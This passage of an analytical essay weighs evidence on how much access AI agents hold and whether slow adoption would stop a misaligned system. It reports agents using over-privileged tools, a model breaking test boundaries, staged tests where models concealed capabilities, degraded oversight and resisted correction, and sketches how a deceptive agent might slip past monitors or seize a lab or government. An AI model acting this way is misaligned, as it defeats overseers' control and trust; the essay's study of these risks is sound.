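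People can also set rules in advance, when they aren't in the middle of something. Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In the study, 113 people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the day's goals required, such as reading bank activity to help with a trip budget. Some participants approved actions individually, some had a model review them, and some wrote their own rules about spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

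The people who wrote rules blocked less overreach than either of the other groups. Salerno and colleagues report that these participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide case by case, which the rules were meant to avoid, and they then approved most of the overreach themselves. The experiment used a scripted day and imaginary money, so it can't show how people would guard their own accounts. Along with the tester experiment, though, it suggests that having a human in the loop for 73 per cent of calls provides much less protection than one would expect from that figure.

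### When agents take more privilege than a task needs

Agents often have far more access than their current task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project. It needs two read-only tools, but if the user connects it with a common type of access key, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. This problem is older than AI agents. The paper cites an analysis of cloud computing in which accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions.

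*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use access they don't need. Each of its 544 scenarios had a task and six simulated tools, three with low privilege and three with higher privilege, and any of the six could do the task. For example, to find out when someone's next meeting is, an agent might use a tool that reads the calendar or one that opens the whole workspace, including emails and files. Some low-privilege tools failed temporarily because of problems such as connection errors. Yang and colleagues counted an agent as over-privileged if it used a high-privilege tool before trying every low-privilege one.

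Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9 per cent, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. GPT-5.2 picked a high-privilege tool straight away in 5 scenarios, but it did so in 13 after one low-privilege tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed.

This definition is strict. After two connection errors, a person might use the administrator's tool without meaning any harm, especially if they suspected that the third option would fail too. The test also doesn't measure whether agents would acquire access, because all six tools were open to them. It does show that an agent with broad permissions can use them for reasons unrelated to its goals. A misaligned agent that used high-privilege tools could be hard to identify, because well-meaning agents also use them after connection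 errors.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (October 2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They told some agents how much privilege each tool carried, told some to use the least privilege they needed, and did both for others. The information alone cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant details in the same format had no such effect. On most models, however, the information mainly delayed the use of high-privilege tools until the agent had tried the others. With both the information and the instruction, the best configuration completed 51.1 per cent of scenarios without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8 per cent. The rest ended in failure or with more privilege than necessary.

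All of these tools were simulated, but a similar case came up in real work. Anthropic reports that someone there asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The auto mode classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

### What none of the data covers

The biggest gap in the evidence is what companies do in private. Stein counted only public tools and regards the results as a lower bound, since a bank that builds its own payment agent has no reason to publish the tools. Anthropic sees the calls that reach its models but little of the system around them. Survey evidence is thin. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025), a survey of 306 practitioners cited by Stein, found that 68 per cent of deployments typically allowed an agent no more than ten steps before a person stepped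 in. This suggests that companies were more restrictive than the longest Claude Code sessions would imply, at least in 2025, but it doesn't show what the agents could do in those ten steps. There is also little public evidence on how AI companies use unreleased models on their own systems.

Public counts may also become less useful over time. The share of new MCP servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. Stein warns that counting published tools will stop working if agents start building their own tools as needed.

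There is also no measure of what many agents could do together. Suppose the company splits the invoice agent's work among three agents, so that one reads the mailbox, another edits supplier records and a third makes payments. Each has modest permissions, and an auditor who checked them one at a time might approve all three. But if they can pass messages to one another, together they have nearly all the access the single agent had. They may also run on the same model, in which case they would all share any unintended goal it had.

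Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa explain why adding up permissions is hard even for one agent. An agent that has read private data keeps that information after losing permission to read more, so its current permissions understate what it can use. They suggest counting everything an agent has had access to since its session began. They leave open how to extend this to agents that hand work to other agents, particularly when the agents have different owners. Within a single company, the count would need a list of every agent, its permissions, the model it runs on, and the channels through which it can pass on information. None of the studies above had such data.

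## Where integration is deep and where it is shallow

Most of the evidence about what agents do comes from software developers, and few businesses work the way they do. The US Census Bureau surveys a wider group, American businesses of every size outside farming, and about 18 per cent of them were using AI in some business function in November 2025. Tran (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, puts the share at 22 per cent by the end of July 2026.

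Earlier figures from the same survey are not comparable with these. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the survey used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. Under that question, adoption was close to 9 per cent in mid-2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), so part of the apparent doubling by November probably comes from the new wording.

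On the new question, AI use has grown slowly, and firms have mostly predicted the growth. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's report on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper. If firms' predictions stay this accurate, a sudden jump in ordinary businesses' use of AI would show up in their plans some months earlier.

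Garcia Luna (2026) reports in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* that most businesses without AI say it doesn't apply to their operations, so caution is not the main reason most firms hold back. The caution that Narayanan and Kapoor expect in high-consequence work may well slow hospitals, but a firm that sees no use for AI has no safety process to complete and could adopt it quickly once someone sells it a suitable product.

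### What the average includes

Other surveys give much higher or lower numbers, depending on what they count. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed the Census answers in more detail. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys firms in its region, and Human Progress' *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs* quotes the latest results.

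| What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function, winter 2025–26 | 18% |
| The same, with each firm counted in proportion to its staff | 32% |
| US firms with at least 250 employees, spring 2026 | 37% |
| Service firms in the New York Fed's region, 2026 | over 60% |
| McKinsey respondents at companies with over $1 billion in revenue who report scaling AI agents | 40% |
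| McKinsey respondents at smaller companies who report scaling AI agents | 22% |

None of these numbers measures how much access AI systems have. A bakery that uses AI to write its advertisements counts as much toward the 18 per cent as a cloud provider that lets an agent create customer accounts, although a misaligned agent could do far more at the cloud provider.

The McKinsey question comes closest to measuring access because it asks about agents. The share at the large companies was 27 per cent a year earlier, while at the smaller ones it has stayed at about 22 per cent. Tinkoff and colleagues define an agent without specifying whether a person approves each step. The respondents also describe their employers from memory, and a manager may not know what another department's agent can access.

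Which parts of a company use agents matters more than how many companies use them. Twelve per cent of McKinsey's respondents report scaling agents in IT, 11 per cent in knowledge management, 10 per cent in software engineering and 3 per cent in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. These are small shares, but IT departments manage passwords, accounts and updates for the rest of the company. An agent there could give a misaligned AI a better foothold than one that runs a production line.

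Most other use of AI is still advisory. Among firms that use AI, Bonney and colleagues found that 52 per cent use it in sales and marketing and 45 per cent in strategy and business development, while production, distribution and sourcing are among the functions least likely to use it. Workers mostly use it to write or edit (85 per cent), and 66 per cent of firms say it only helps with existing tasks, without replacing any. Only about one in ten businesses answered the survey, some 117,000 in all.

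AI use is also limited within occupations. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) estimates that in more than 80 per cent of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI, but that in only 40 per cent do at least half use it. A misaligned chatbot could therefore give bad advice to some workers in most occupations, but could reach a majority of workers in fewer than half of them.

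### AI developers

AI companies appear to have handed AI much more of their work, though nearly all the detailed figures come from Anthropic. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. On GitHub, Claude Code accounts for about 4.5 per cent of all public commits (saved changes to code), according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The GitHub figure leaves out other companies' tools, so it understates how much code AI writes elsewhere, but the gap suggests that Anthropic uses its own product far more heavily than most programmers do.

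An engineer at Anthropic still sets the goal and is responsible for reviewing the result, but Claude can have access to very sensitive systems during a task. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, the computing runs used to make AI models. An engineer gave Claude a little background text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting after another on the live system, found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A misaligned agent in its place would have had access to the systems used to train later models.

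An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed code changes before they are merged. Anthropic estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But those bugs were mistakes, and the reviewer probably offers less protection against misalignment. If it shared an unintended goal with the model that wrote the code, it might approve a change that served that goal.

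In September Anthropic published a broader measure, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic judged from its internal records that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at the "collaborates" or "leads" level, and none was fully autonomous. The index measures how much of the work Claude does, but a task that Claude leads may need very little access or a great deal.

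The number of agents better indicates how closely people can supervise them. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, blocking over 21,000 actions in total. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Anthropic's agents therefore take most individual actions alone, within limits that software enforces, even though people supervise the tasks. The blocks are hard to interpret because many may have stopped honest mistakes, and nobody can count the harmful actions the software missed.

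Anthropic's employees are now short of time to direct and check their AI agents' work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an October study in which Anthropic found that agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. By August, the agents that employees directed were nevertheless running for six times as many hours as the employees worked. The Russian news report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) points out that running time is not the same as useful work. It adds that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week, so those teams either spend that time or leave some output unread.

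The only detailed look outsiders have had is METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from August to October 2026 with access to staff and unpublished results. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. METR credited roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, and found that researchers mostly used the models as assistants. The estimate rests partly on tests that are easy to grade, which may exaggerate real progress. Citing confidentiality, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

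Comparable figures for other laboratories are scarce. Public evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on what *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that the existing data come mainly from capability tests, which may not reflect how much real research AI does. It proposes tracking the extent of automation directly, along with whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps up.

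### Government and the armed forces

Government staff use AI often, but mostly in ways that leave any action to a person. The AI Futures Project cites a 2025 survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI "daily or several times a week". That figure measures how often employees use AI, not what AI systems can do in government networks.

Advice can still have large effects. In April 2025 several news organisations reported that AI might have helped to set the tariffs the United States had just announced. When people asked four popular models how to calculate a tariff policy, all four recommended much the same unusual method. The government denied using AI, and the AI Futures Project presents the story only as plausible. If it were true, a model would have influenced trade with most of the world without being connected to any government system. A misaligned model could try to do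 the same, but somebody would have to ask it the right question and adopt the answer without much checking.

The public evidence on the armed forces is even thinner. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The AI Futures Project had not expected such contracts until late 2026. The contracts show that the military is willing to pay for AI, but not what it will connect the AI to. The group says it does not know all the details of how the military uses AI.

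### Finance

Finance and insurance firms are among the heavier users of AI in U.S. Census Bureau data. At the start of May 2026, 33.9 per cent of them used it, compared with 19.8 per cent of all firms and about 14 per cent of retail firms. About 39 per cent of finance and insurance firms expected to use AI within six months. The Bureau found no significant change in either finance figure since December.

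These figures count a three-person insurance agency the same as a national bank, so we can't tell from them whether the few institutions that handle most payments have connected AI to those payments. They also don't distinguish AI that gives advice from AI that acts. Financial firms have long used software that acts without human approval, such as trading programs that place orders and fraud filters that stop card payments. Most of those programs can do only one narrow task, however, and a misaligned trading program couldn't send an email. An agent that can read, write and make payments would be a bigger change than the same number of new trading programs. Stein's count of public payment tools doesn't measure how many banks run such agents. To find out how much a misaligned system could reach, a financial regulator would have to ask each firm which AI systems can move money, up to what total,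 and whether a person approves each transfer.

### Power, water and industrial control

How deeply AI is integrated into power grids and water systems depends on whether it can send commands to equipment. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, that operators have traditionally relied on separate networks, stable procedures and decisions made at human speed. They think organisations in these sectors are adopting AI faster than they are learning to check it.

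The paper's main example is an assistant that helps a grid operator diagnose faults and plan maintenance. It reads manuals, incident records and notes on the network's layout, but it can't switch anything itself. An attacker corrupts one of its sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An operator short of time accepts it, and the strain spreads to neighbouring systems. A misaligned assistant could give the same advice without any attacker, but it would depend on the operator's trust each time, and an operator who traced one bad recommendation to the assistant could stop using it.

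Thapa and colleagues also describe "shadow AI", which staff use without approval or any record. An engineer might paste an error message into a public chatbot because it is faster than calling a colleague. The AI Futures Project cites a study from about 2024 in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals to adopt it. Official figures therefore probably understate how often AI advises people in sensitive jobs. A public chatbot has no connection to the equipment, but an employee who installs an unapproved agent on a work computer may give it access to everything the employee can reach.

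Integration seems to be shallowest in physical work. Few of McKinsey's respondents report scaling agents in manufacturing, and the Census results for production and distribution are similar. Such figures may not reveal a single unsafely connected plant, though one may be enough to put a town's water supply at risk. Even the AI Futures Project concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry than in offices, especially where firms would need robots or rebuilt factories, though it expects AI to help overcome them.

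### The three adopters that might matter most

The AI Futures Project argues that the adopters who matter most are AI laboratories, governments and the military. The laboratories are lightly regulated and good at using AI, and nothing stops them from using their latest models immediately. The group expects this to speed up AI research until the laboratories have extremely capable systems, which could then clear obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. If that is right, even a ten-year delay in adopting AI at a hospital would not hold up these developments.

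Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about the laboratories. They think that benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, so faster progress in methods would not by itself bring the risks closer. They also expect AI to take over AI research gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that the change would be gradual, but replies that change without sudden jumps can still be very fast.

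Anthropic's figures weaken the distinction between development and deployment. Its 30,000 agents develop AI while acting on a large company's computers, and some have access to the clusters that train its models. Slow adoption by banks and hospitals does not limit that access. METR's estimate supports the AI Futures Project's claim that AI speeds up a laboratory's research. There is much less evidence for the further claim that the resulting systems could overcome obstacles in the rest of the world. Research that goes 1.9 times as fast, mostly with AI as an assistant, is still far from research that AI does on its own.

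Of the three, only control of a military's command systems would give a misaligned AI physical force directly. But weapons need crews, fuel and repairs, and separate units might stop obeying orders that made no sense to them. An AI agent in a supply office would not control command systems, and the public evidence does not show which kind of position AI systems now hold.

An AI that controlled a government would have legal authority, confidential information and a large staff to carry out its instructions. Where governments use AI mainly for advice, a system would have to gain that control by influencing many officials, while courts, opposition parties and journalists looked for mistakes. Those checks would be weaker if the same model also advised the people doing the checking. A government could order a laboratory to hand over computing power or change its safety rules, so political control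 might lead to technical control, but only if people at the laboratory complied.

A laboratory has the computing power, the model weights and the training process for the next model, but an agent does not control any of these merely by working there. To change a successor's goals, it would have to get the change past the monitoring software, the reviewing model and the engineer, and then past whatever tests the company runs before release. If it succeeded, the change would reach every customer who used the new model.

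What a misaligned system could gain from controlling a laboratory depends on how much access customers give the laboratory's models. If a thousand companies had let the old model make payments, and replaced it with a new one without reviewing its permissions, the new model would start with access to a thousand payment systems. If the companies had used the old model only in a chat window, the new one would at first reach only the people who read its replies. Slow integration outside the laboratories would therefore still limit the gain, unless the new model could get enough access without its customers' permission.

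## Whether a misaligned system would be stopped before it is trusted

"AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the strongest case that slow integration protects people. Its argument has four premises: what matters about an AI system is its power, which is different from its intelligence; AI does harm mainly when people deploy it, not while they develop it; organisations are slow to adopt AI for work where mistakes have serious consequences; and a system has to prove reliable at less important tasks before anyone gives it more important ones.

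Narayanan and Kapoor respond to an old thought experiment about an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes the order literally, gains control of the world's resources and turns everything into paperclips. They question whether such a system would get that far. They give the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

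In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restated their case in two parts in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The economic part is that better AI won't by itself remove the barriers to adoption, so its effects will arrive gradually. The safety part is that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment (getting the systems to pursue the goals people intend), and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They add that a reader can accept either part without the other. Even good evidence that adoption is slow therefore doesn't settle whether slow adoption would stop a misaligned system.

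### Power and the limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. The worry about AI is that growing capability gives systems more power, and that more power leads to a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing, but they want to stop it from turning into power. People who worry about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) tend to think nobody can prevent that, so they focus on the systems' goals.

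The distinction is real, since the same model has very different power as a payment agent than it has in a chat window. The September restatement extends this distinction. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

A more capable system can sometimes overcome a limit even when the limit lies outside it, just as a more skilled burglar can open more locks. A bank's rule that two people must approve a large transfer is only as strong as those two people are hard to fool. By contrast, nothing the AI learns will turn a valve that someone has to turn by hand. Power does differ from intelligence, but how easily intelligence can be turned into power varies from limit to limit, and the essay doesn't distinguish between limits on this basis.

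Narayanan and Kapoor are also confident because they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI, outside a few activities such as chess where speed is decisive. They apply this to persuasion too, which a system might use to gain access through people. If they are right, defenders will improve along with attackers. The AI Futures Project replies that nothing makes the present human level a natural ceiling, and that the defenders' AI might itself be misaligned. In the worst branch of its own scenario, the United States and China each rely on a misaligned AI for defence against the other, and the two AIs make a deal.

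Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, debated this point with Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025). She doubted that people could rely on some AI systems to keep others in check if all of them were misaligned in similar ways. Narayanan agreed that he was assuming defenders would keep up. He also expected a warning before things went badly wrong, and said that if none came, the most likely reason would be that people hadn't measured the right things.

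### Harm before deployment

If AI does harm mainly through deployment, people can refuse it or add safeguards at every stage between a new model and its everyday use.

In 2026, AI agents did harm without passing through any of these stages. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes three incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke through the boundaries set for them and acted against real systems without authorisation. One happened during cyber testing that the UK AI Security Institute had permitted. No customer had adopted anything, so a hospital committee's caution could not have helped.

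The premise could still hold if tests and internal use count as deployment, which seems reasonable because in both cases people have given a model tools and let it act. But the premise is then much less reassuring, because a developer can begin this kind of deployment on the day a model finishes training, without approval from anyone outside the company.

Narayanan had already told Cotra that people should assume every model can escape and reproduce itself, and that safety shouldn't depend on escape being hard. This was partly caution, but he also worried that a world that relied on preventing escape would have no practice in dealing with it. The first failure would then be sudden and might involve a very strong model. If weak models escaped first, defenders could build up something like an immune system.

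So his argument still holds even though AI systems can acquire access, as long as early escapes are small and somebody improves the defences after each one. The incidents of 2026 could turn out to be the mild infections he had in mind, but that depends on how institutions respond, and the record so far isn't encouraging. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue again for resilience, meaning an improved ability to cope with unexpected developments, and discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

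### Cautious institutions and quick individuals

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is adopted slowly in consequential work. They rely on a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as reoffend or make an insurance claim. Most of these uses still run on decades-old statistical methods. Safety is a major reason, because it is harder to foresee every condition a more complex model will meet. Regulators also step in after accidents. For example, the new rules that followed the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, included circuit breakers that halt trading.

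Narayanan and Kapoor cite, as a reason for caution, a tool that the hospital software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when Epic validated it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. The developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and that information doesn't exist yet when a prediction would be useful. The example does support caution, but it also shows that a faulty system can pass validation and reach patients. People found the fault by comparing the alarms with what happened to the patients, and they would have had a harder time finding it in a system whose errors left no such trace.

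The AI Futures Project expects the boldest adopters to determine how fast AI is adopted, so it thinks hospitals buying prediction tools are a poor guide. Its favourite example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In July 2025 Grok's developer released an update without adequate testing, and the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent abuse for hours. The developer withdrew it briefly and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

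Grok failed an early test in public. As Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, the fault showed quickly and its developer, xAI, pulled the system. They would not predict how little trust it lost. xAI was one of four companies that won US defence contracts at around the same time. A contract with a company isn't a decision to trust its chatbot with weapons, so the example is weaker evidence than the AI Futures Project would like, but nobody seems to have treated the failure as disqualifying.

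Cotra argues that Narayanan is discussing when AI will have spread everywhere, which depends on the most conservative adopters, while she is asking where the first disaster could happen, which takes only one careless adopter. She adds that harmful uses don't have to wait for regulators or for customers to feel comfortable.

Many people also use AI without asking their employer. The AI Futures Project cites the study in which most doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and one from 2024 in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. The group's post doesn't describe the respondents or the questions in either survey. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the claim about doctors with an American Medical Association survey. Most of its respondents also used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent had asked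 a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

Both figures could be right, because using ChatGPT for clinical decisions may mean anything from checking a drug interaction to asking about a particular patient, and a second opinion on a diagnosis is one narrow use. The AMA figure is the better guide to how often doctors use AI for a second opinion, and it barely changed. Narayanan and Kapoor add that this use is sensible, because even an unreliable AI can help catch errors, and that malpractice law and professional codes discourage doctors from simply deferring to it. They say less about the lawyers, though courts have caught some filing briefs that cited nonexistent cases generated by AI.

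For a misaligned system, the percentages matter less than the lack of oversight when adoption is unofficial. Narayanan and Kapoor picture an organisation that tries a system on small tasks, watches the results and then decides whether to give it more responsibility. When a doctor uses a chatbot on her phone without the hospital's approval, there is no trial, nobody records its mistakes, and the hospital can't withdraw it. This is tolerable at present because the chatbot has so little access, but it would be much less so if the doctor could connect an agent to patients' records just as casually.

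### How a deceptive system could earn a good record

The last premise is that systems must prove themselves first. That requirement protects well against a system that misreads instructions, but poorly against one that behaves well until it has enough access to misbehave. Researchers call this second case deceptive alignment, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour.

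Invented numbers can illustrate why a trial that removes careless agents may not remove deceptive ones. Suppose a company tries out agents on 100 small tasks and rejects any that makes a serious error. Of the candidates, 90 per cent are reliable, 9 per cent are careless and misread their instructions on one task in twenty, and 1 per cent are deceptive, meaning that they are misaligned but behave well as long as they have little access. A careless agent gets through all 100 tasks with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so the trial removes almost all the careless agents. Every deceptive agent passes. Among the agents that pass, about 0.06 per cent are careless and 1.1 per cent are deceptive, up slightly from 1 per cent before the trial.

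Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an important engineering problem for developers to work on before and during deployment. They point out that testing for it is already standard in evaluating powerful models, and that advances in AI help with detection as well as deception. Defenders can look inside the system, which an employer can't do with an employee, and if they miss something, the security around the system can still stop it. They also think that training a system to pursue a single score over a long period, the method most notorious for producing strange goals, tends to produce agents that prove useless in the real world before they become dangerous.

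In the calculation, this gives the company some chance of exposing a deceptive agent on each task. Even a 2 per cent chance per task would expose about 87 per cent of deceptive agents over 100 tasks, and their share among the agents that pass would fall from 1.1 to about 0.15 per cent.

That result assumes that each task gives the monitor an independent chance to catch the agent. If an agent's way of hiding works because the monitor can't tell it from honest work, it will probably get past the hundredth check as easily as the first, and so will every copy of the agent at every other company. The developer also gets most of the advantage of looking inside the model. A bank that rents a model over the internet sees only what the model does. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say the value of this advantage depends on how people design the system and how much they invest in understanding its internals.

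A misaligned system could also pass its trials without hiding anything. The agent that researchers trained to collect a coin would have passed every trial in which the coin sat in its usual place, because its wrong goal and the right one led to the same spot. An invoice agent that wants few supplier complaints may reconcile invoices perfectly for a year, since accurate payments also keep suppliers happy. The two goals would lead to different actions only when the company gave it the power to overpay. Trials with limited access can't test what a system would do with more.

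People don't always base their trust on performance, either. Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically, which fits the idea that people give a system more permissions as it proves reliable. But the professional testers refused a dangerous command less often late in a session, probably because they had got used to saying yes, since they hadn't learned anything about the agent that made the command safer.

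Market pressure could help, and Narayanan and Kapoor find evidence for this in self-driving cars. Waymo, the most careful of the four companies they compare, leads the field, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which had worse safety records, dropped out. They say the market and regulators did much less about social media, partly because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a harm. Responsibility for a car crash is easier to establish. Harm from a system that conceals what it is doing would be hard to trace, as with social media, so market pressure would be weakest against the kind of misalignment that trials also miss.

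### Ordinary security against a very capable adversary

If a deceptive system passes its trials, safety depends on the defences around it, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the main protection. The AI Futures Project expects these defences to fail against far more capable systems. It compares such systems to a national intelligence service, drawing on a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all adversaries into the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and everyone else.

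People who do ordinary security work, such as protecting a company's email, can assume that the spam filter isn't plotting against them, that no attacker will spend a government's resources on them, and that hackers won't overturn the legal system that punishes hacking. Intelligence agencies can't assume these things. They have excellent computer security and still put great effort into finding out whether their own staff are loyal. By analogy, people who face a very capable AI would have to care about what it wants as well as what it can access.

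The analogy shows why Narayanan and Kapoor can agree with the AI Futures Project about today's controls but disagree completely about whether those controls are enough. It doesn't show that such an AI is coming. The AI Futures Project relies on its forecasts for that claim, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. The AI Futures Project appreciates their candour but thinks the omission undermines their conclusions about arms races. The US military depends on models made by civilian companies, so the wish to stay ahead of a rival could stop the government from restraining those companies. The omission also matters for the claim about trust, because armed forces could give a system far more dangerous access than a bank could, and outsiders couldn't check whether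 it had earned that access by doing well at lesser tasks.

### What the two groups agreed

In July 2025 members of both camps met at a workshop to identify their strongest disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find few. That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario. They agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top human experts, and do nearly everything people do faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect industries to hand over tasks to AI slowly, as they become convinced that it is reliable enough.

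They also agree that nobody has solved alignment and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. People should therefore treat every system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. Current systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions.

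This goes beyond the essay published seven months earlier. In that essay, a system that performed reliably would gradually be given more consequential decisions, and deception was an engineering problem. If evaluations often miss misalignment, a clean record is not enough reason to give a system control of a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor might answer, correctly, that they always wanted limits on a system whatever its record. Even so, the joint statement puts less weight on a system's trial period and more on never granting it that power.

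Both camps favour the spread of AI through the economy because it brings benefits, helps defenders and shows people where AI is weak. This is compatible with their rule about critical systems if most of the new uses give AI little power. But it is hard to know how much access is too much when a system might use a small amount to acquire more, and the statement gives no threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with *AI 2027* about what comes later. *AI 2027* says it may make sense to hand over important responsibilities once developers can rigorously show that a system is aligned or under adequate control. It predicts that other control mechanisms will fail as AI becomes superhuman, and so treats solving alignment as essential. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need long experience of the real world, and they don't expect it soon. They accept that their view will have failed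 if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade.

### Evidence since 2025

Ordinary American firms' use of AI has risen slowly, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, which supports the economic part of their case. Events inside the AI companies bear more directly on the safety part. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine seeing clearly into these companies and finding that AI systems were rapidly gaining deference across broad areas, leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving significant sums of money. He said this would be strong evidence and would substantially change his views.

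Anthropic's figures resemble part of that picture, since the share of its research and development that Claude "leads" grew very quickly in 2026. But people still supervise that work, and the figures cover research, not purchasing or company money. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their own essays, includes an August 2026 piece that concludes from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. They wrote in 2025 that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, so this finding probably matters most to their confidence in that thesis. Two case studies are a thin basis for the conclusion, though, and the piece's subtitle calls the evidence early.

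Narayanan also said it would be a big shift if by 2026 a general-purpose assistant could reliably send emails and book flights without special preparation. None of the joint statement's signatories would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. In February 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published research with Stephan Rabanser that tries to measure the gap between what agents can do and what they do dependably. A wide gap would be reassuring because it would suggest that firms won't soon trust agents with important work. It would be much less reassuring about a system that breaks in somewhere, since that system may need to succeed only once.

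The evidence on deception comes from tests that researchers staged. Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that models in these tests have concealed capabilities, degraded oversight, resisted correction and used coercion to reach their goals under pressure. No study has shown that a model in public use has a lasting goal incompatible with human control. The tests support Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, because researchers caught the behaviour, but they can't show how often a model has done the same thing unnoticed.

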